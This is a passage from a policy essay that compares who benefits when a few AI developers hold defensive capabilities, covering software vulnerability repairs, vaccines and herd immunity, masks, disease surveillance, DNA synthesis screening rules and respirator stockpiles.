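In the earlier illustration, repairs to shared code prevented three intrusions a year at each organisation that installed them. At that rate, withholding the repairs from an outsider for 30 days would lead to roughly 0.25 more intrusions, on average. Withholding them for five months, roughly how long open models take to catch up, would lead to 1.25 more. A holder that can only delay public repairs therefore has little bargaining power, unless the delay falls during a very damaging attack.

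Continuing services give suppliers more leverage. A bank that relies on Lightwell for repairs to an old version can't leave until it has moved its systems to a newer one, which can take months. A developer that knows of thousands of unreported flaws in maintainers' code also has leverage over them, because it decides when to report the flaws and how long to wait before publishing them.

Governments have the most power to withhold shared defences because they can cut off all of a holder's customers at once. The US administration did this to Anthropic's customers in June 2026, then relented within weeks. The dispute was over the danger of the models, and the administration was not trying to extract concessions from users, but they still lost access.

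Several commitments would limit this power:

- **A deadline that starts at confirmation.** Anthropic's 30 days begin when maintainers receive a report, so a confirmed flaw can wait unreported for as long as Anthropic lacks the capacity to send it. The hashes in its public ledger would let outsiders check a stricter promise.
- **A date for every private repair to become public.** Athena's members could keep their head start, but nobody could turn it into a permanent advantage.
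- **Embargo lists based on need.** A published rule could admit operators according to how many people depend on them, whether or not they contribute money.
- **Notice before withdrawal.** Customers would keep the repaired versions they already have, and get enough time to find another supplier.

The holders would make most of these promises to people who can't enforce them. A non-profit host such as the Linux Foundation helps, but its members supply the engineers and the money. A competing holder might be a better safeguard, because an organisation that one developer refuses could turn to the other. Anthropic and OpenAI compete in this way, though both helped found Akrites and answer to the same government.

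## The same split in biological defence

A tetanus vaccination protects only the person who gets it, because tetanus bacteria live in soil, enter the body through wounds and do not spread from person to person. Measles spreads between people through the air, so a measles vaccination also protects those whom the vaccinated person could have infected.

| Defence | Who benefits | What the benefit depends on |
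|---|---|---|
| Tetanus vaccine | The vaccinated person | That person's own dose |
| Respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters air | Mainly the wearer | A good fit, and wearing it |
| Cleaner indoor air | Everyone in the room | Whoever runs the building |
| Measles vaccine | The vaccinated person and the people around them | How many others have had it |
| Early-warning surveillance | Anyone who can act on a warning | Whether the people who collect the data publish the results |
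| Screening of DNA orders | Everyone | Every supplier taking part |

The measles vaccine complicates the case for giving defensive AI to a few holders, because it shows that a defence can benefit everyone and still need many people to adopt it. One vaccination does almost nothing to protect a town, unlike one repair to a shared software library, which can protect all its users.

### How many people need the vaccine

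Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, one case infects only

R₀·(1 − p)

others on average. Outbreaks die out when this number is below 1, which means that

p > 1 − 1/R₀

The right-hand side is the herd-immunity threshold. Estimates of R₀ for measles usually range from 12 to 18. At an R₀ of 15, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93%. If the vaccine works in 97% of the people who get it, about 96% of the population must be vaccinated to reach that threshold.

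With 80% of a town immune, each measles case infects three more people, who infect nine, who infect 27. With 95% immune, each case infects 0.75 people on average, and an outbreak averages about four cases. This also helps protect babies too young for the vaccine. These figures hold only if people mix evenly, so a town at 95% can still have a large outbreak in a school where many parents have refused the vaccine.

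Parents have less to gain from vaccinating their own child once nearly all other children are immune. Varian found the same temptation to free-ride among people who share a computer system.

### Pneumococcal disease in the United States after 2000

Vaccinating a well-chosen minority can sometimes protect everyone else. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that many people carry in the nose and throat without falling ill, but it can cause pneumonia and meningitis. In 2000 the United States licensed a vaccine against seven strains of the bacterium for children under five, who made up about 7% of the population.

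The CDC, the US public health agency, measured the results up to 2003 in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Routine Vaccination of Children*. It tracked invasive disease, in which the bacteria reach places such as the blood, in areas with about 16 million residents, then projected the numbers to the whole country.

| Change in yearly cases, 2003 against 1998–1999 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Prevented directly, in vaccinated children | 9,140 |
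| Prevented indirectly, because fewer people spread the bacteria | 20,459 |
| Added by strains that the vaccine doesn't cover | 4,721 |
| Net reduction | 24,878 |

Indirect protection accounted for 69% of the prevented cases. To estimate the direct effect, the CDC multiplied young children's cases before the vaccine by the share who had received three doses (68.1%) and by the vaccine's efficacy in a trial (93.9%). If the vaccine had protected only the children who got it, disease from the seven strains would have fallen by about 64% in this age group, but it fell by 94%. Among people aged 65 and over, who did not get this vaccine, the rate of disease from these strains fell from 33.6 cases per 100,000 to 11.9.

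The CDC called the split a crude estimate. One or two doses may partly protect a child, so some of the benefit counted as indirect may have been direct. For this reason, the CDC used a range of doses in a later analysis of 2005 data. But partly vaccinated children can't explain the fall in disease among the elderly. Nor can a separate 23-strain vaccine for adults, because disease from the strains that only it covers rose by 11% in people aged five and over.

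Whether a vaccine's benefit is shared can depend on how the vaccine works. *Pneumococcal Vaccination in Adults* reports that the children's pneumococcal vaccine stops the bacteria from settling in the nose, while the older type of adult vaccine doesn't. A person who has had the older adult vaccine may be safer but can still pass the bacteria on, so that vaccine is close to a private defence. The children's vaccine targets the same bacteria, but its benefit is largely shared.

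An increase in cases from strains outside the vaccine offset 16% of the gain, rather like the shift of attacks to unprotected targets. According to the CDC, people aged five and over avoided roughly 16,000 cases from the vaccine's strains and had about 4,000 more from the others, a net reduction of about 12,000.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In South Africa, disease from the vaccine's strains fell by 57% among adults aged 25 to 44, who were not vaccinated. *Limited indirect effects of an infant pneumococcal vaccination program* (van der Linden, Imöhl and Perniciaro, 2019) found that in Germany, reported cases of all strains among people aged 60 and over rose from 1.64 to 10.08 per 100,000 after infant vaccination began. The early German figure is so far below the American one that better reporting probably explains much of the rise. Still, more than a decade into the programme,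 strains covered by the newer 13-strain children's vaccine caused 31% of cases in this age group, so the indirect protection was incomplete.

### Masks, air and early warnings

A respirator's protection factor is the ratio of particles outside the mask to particles inside, so at a factor of 100 the wearer breathes in 1% of the particles. *The four pillars*, a forum post that sets out a plan for defending against engineered pandemics, gives a factor of roughly 10 to 100 for a disposable N95 mask and 100 to more than 1,000 for an elastomeric respirator, a rubbery reusable mask with replaceable filters. The plan comes from a team led by Andrew Snyder-Beattie at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours.

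Many reusable masks have a valve that lets exhaled air out unfiltered, so they protect the wearer but do little for anyone the wearer might infect. Suppose the mask also filters exhaled air, and cuts particles by a factor of 100 in each direction. If an infected person and a neighbour both wear one, the neighbour breathes in one in 10,000 of the particles they would breathe in if neither wore a mask. A small change in design turns a private defence into a partly shared one.

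Cleaner air protects people who do nothing themselves, much as a repair to a company's server protects its customers. A building's owner can filter the air or install far-UVC lamps, which kill germs with ultraviolet light. Because the owner pays and visitors benefit, owners will probably do less of this than visitors would want. *Everyday clean air* suggests cleaning indoor air all the time, as cities already clean drinking water, and suggests that a visible benefit such as fewer kindergarten absences might persuade people. It acknowledges that the case needs more recent examples than a school's experience in 1937.

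Surveillance produces information, which one country can use without leaving less for another. One method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a germ that nobody was looking for. *The four pillars* sets a goal of identifying any new germ at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month, so the alarm has to come by the time roughly 0.1% of people have been infected.

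A laboratory that detects a germ can keep the result secret, perhaps because its government fears travel bans or wants to order medicines before other countries do. Surveillance is a shared defence only after someone publishes the results, just as a bank's warnings about attackers protect others only if the bank shares them.

### What a few holders of AI can do

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI could speed up research on vaccines and drugs, detect outbreaks earlier and help with the response. The report also treats screening DNA orders as an important defence, because buying synthetic DNA is probably the simplest way to make a modified germ.

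A few holders may be enough to design a particular vaccine or drug, because any factory with the right equipment and permission can use a successful design. But people need protection from many diseases, and a handful of companies will tend to choose those with paying customers. A larger number of competent holders would therefore probably cover more diseases. Each would need access to a laboratory that can test its designs, since AI-generated designs often fail.

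Many of these design tools are already public, so no one can control who uses them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those high-risk tools were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Developers can still restrict access to new tools. Google DeepMind, for example, limits its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. But such restrictions protect less when a similar tool is free to download.

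For surveillance, a few holders can do the analysis if many people collect the samples. One good model could search the world's sequencing data for unusual growth, and a second analyst with the same model would do little more than check its results. But no model can detect a germ in a region where nobody takes samples, however many analysts there are elsewhere.

*The four pillars* predicts that AI will favour the defender in detection, because checking whether something is dangerous should be easier than creating it. This is plausible for a germ that is already spreading, since infected people provide evidence of what it does. It is less convincing for a DNA sequence that someone has ordered, because the checker has to predict what the sequence would do. Bengio and colleagues also mention research suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

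### Why every DNA supplier has to screen

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of sequences from known germs and toxins. If an order matches, they look into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

The benefit is shared as widely as any in this field, since preventing a pandemic protects everyone. But the defence depends on its weakest supplier. Suppose that 19 of 20 suppliers each stop 95% of dangerous orders and the last one doesn't screen. A criminal who picked a supplier at random would fail about 90% of the time, but one who knew which supplier didn't screen would always succeed.

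Suppliers also have a commercial reason to neglect screening. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, explains that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, so a company that skips it may win the order. He runs a DNA maker that screens and would gain commercially if Congress put the same costs on his competitors, but the incentive he describes is real. A careless DNA supplier also passes nearly all of the danger on to other people, whereas a firm that neglects its own computer security suffers when it is hacked.

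*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how researchers showed that AI protein-design tools could produce variants that existing screening methods did not reliably detect. They disclosed the gap responsibly, and revised methods detected the variants much better. As with a software flaw, a few researchers found the weakness and a few developers improved the screening, but each supplier still had to adopt the better version.

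A few organisations can therefore build and maintain the screening tool, as long as every supplier uses it. The US policy of 5 November 2026 comes close to this arrangement. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the standards agency NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and test the screening tools. Anyone who buys DNA with federal life-science funding must use a certified supplier, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The rules take full effect in October 2027, and an institution that breaks them can lose federal funding for up to five years.

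The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A certified machine must refuse any job that an approved screening tool hasn't authorised. Without this rule, each machine could become another point where screening fails.

Approved tools will report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI. Reporting makes screening less dependent on the weakest supplier, because a criminal who tries a careful supplier first may trigger an investigation before finding a careless one. It also helps when someone splits a suspicious design among several suppliers, which no single supplier can easily notice.

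The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Two bills in Congress would extend the rules to all suppliers, and the Senate version would have the Commerce Department write them, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Foreign suppliers are harder to reach. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that access to the American market could persuade many of them to screen. That incentive doesn't apply to suppliers with no American customers. The paper also notes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand.

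### Somebody has to make the doses

The main difference from software is that most biological protection is a physical object. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials. Even then, a dose given to one person was not available to another.

Faster design achieves little on its own, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country of 300 million people needs two doses each, and its factories make 10 million doses a week. Design takes eight weeks and production takes 60, so the last person waits 68 weeks, leaving trials aside. If AI cuts design to one week, the wait is still 61 weeks. If design still takes eight weeks but factory capacity doubles, the wait falls to 38 weeks. AI could also help improve the factories, but people would still have to build them.

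With software, most of the delay comes after the fix is available to everyone, and a user who installs it doesn't hold up anyone else. When a vaccine is scarce, giving it to some people first makes others wait. A few holders of AI can supply a vaccine's design for the whole world, but unless they or others also pay for manufacturing, the people at the back of the queue get no protection from it for a long time.

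Masks are just as rival. The United States had about 540 million disposable N95s in its national stockpile in 2022 and has about 50 million essential workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. At one mask a day, the stockpile would last those workers less than 11 days. A reusable respirator costs $20 to $40 and lasts thousands of shifts, so one for each worker would cost $1 billion to $2 billion and could last a whole pandemic.

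Somebody has to buy these masks before they are needed. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that people can't design and build most defences of this kind quickly once prevention has failed.

### Who should keep the masks

*You should get a reusable mask* makes the case for personal stockpiles with a rough calculation. Covid killed about 0.2% of the world's population and the 1918 flu about 2.5%, which suggests a yearly risk of about 0.02% of dying in a pandemic. Over the ten years that an unused mask lasts, the risk is 0.2%. If the mask halves that risk, the owner avoids a 0.1% chance of death. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14 million, so this reduction is worth $14,000, while the mask costs $30 to $60.

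The yearly risk is estimated from only two pandemics, and the halving is a guess. The author notes, however, that the mask would still be worth buying if the benefit were 100 times smaller. One commenter suggested waiting for a pandemic and paying double. The author replied that good masks were essentially unavailable at the start of Covid.

Buying a mask privately can help or harm other people, depending on when it is bought. Someone who buys one years before a pandemic adds to demand while factories have time to meet it, and leaves one more for somebody else in the emergency. In the first week of a pandemic, the same purchase takes a mask from another buyer.

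The case for public provision starts with people whom others depend on but who won't buy a mask in advance or can't afford one. A power-station worker's mask protects mainly the worker, but it also helps keep the power on for people sheltering at home. *The four pillars* cites estimates that protecting 12 to 45 million such workers would probably be enough to prevent the collapse of American infrastructure. Its goal is for most of the world's critical workers to have a good respirator within 24 hours of an emergency.

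| Who keeps the masks | Main advantage | Who may go without |
|---|---|---|
| Households | The mask is there on the first day | People who are poor or didn't plan ahead |
| Employers | The masks reach workers whom everyone depends on | People with other jobs, or none |
| The federal stockpile | Officials can send masks where the outbreak is worst | Anyone still waiting for a delivery |

The Federation of American Scientists recommends that employers, the government and households all keep protective equipment. Under its proposal, employers that receive federal emergency funding would have to keep at least one reusable respirator for each critical worker, at about $3 a year per worker. The government would add to its own stock and encourage households to keep masks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators* (2024) proposes a federal stockpile beginning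 with 200,000 respirators for about $10 million, which would cover only 0.4% of the 50 million essential workers.

Public stockpiles also tend to shrink once the emergency has passed. Many states have begun to discard expiring masks bought in 2020, because storage costs money every year and its value is hard to see. Masks at workplaces may survive budget cuts better, since employers can use them during wildfires and flu outbreaks and then put them back.
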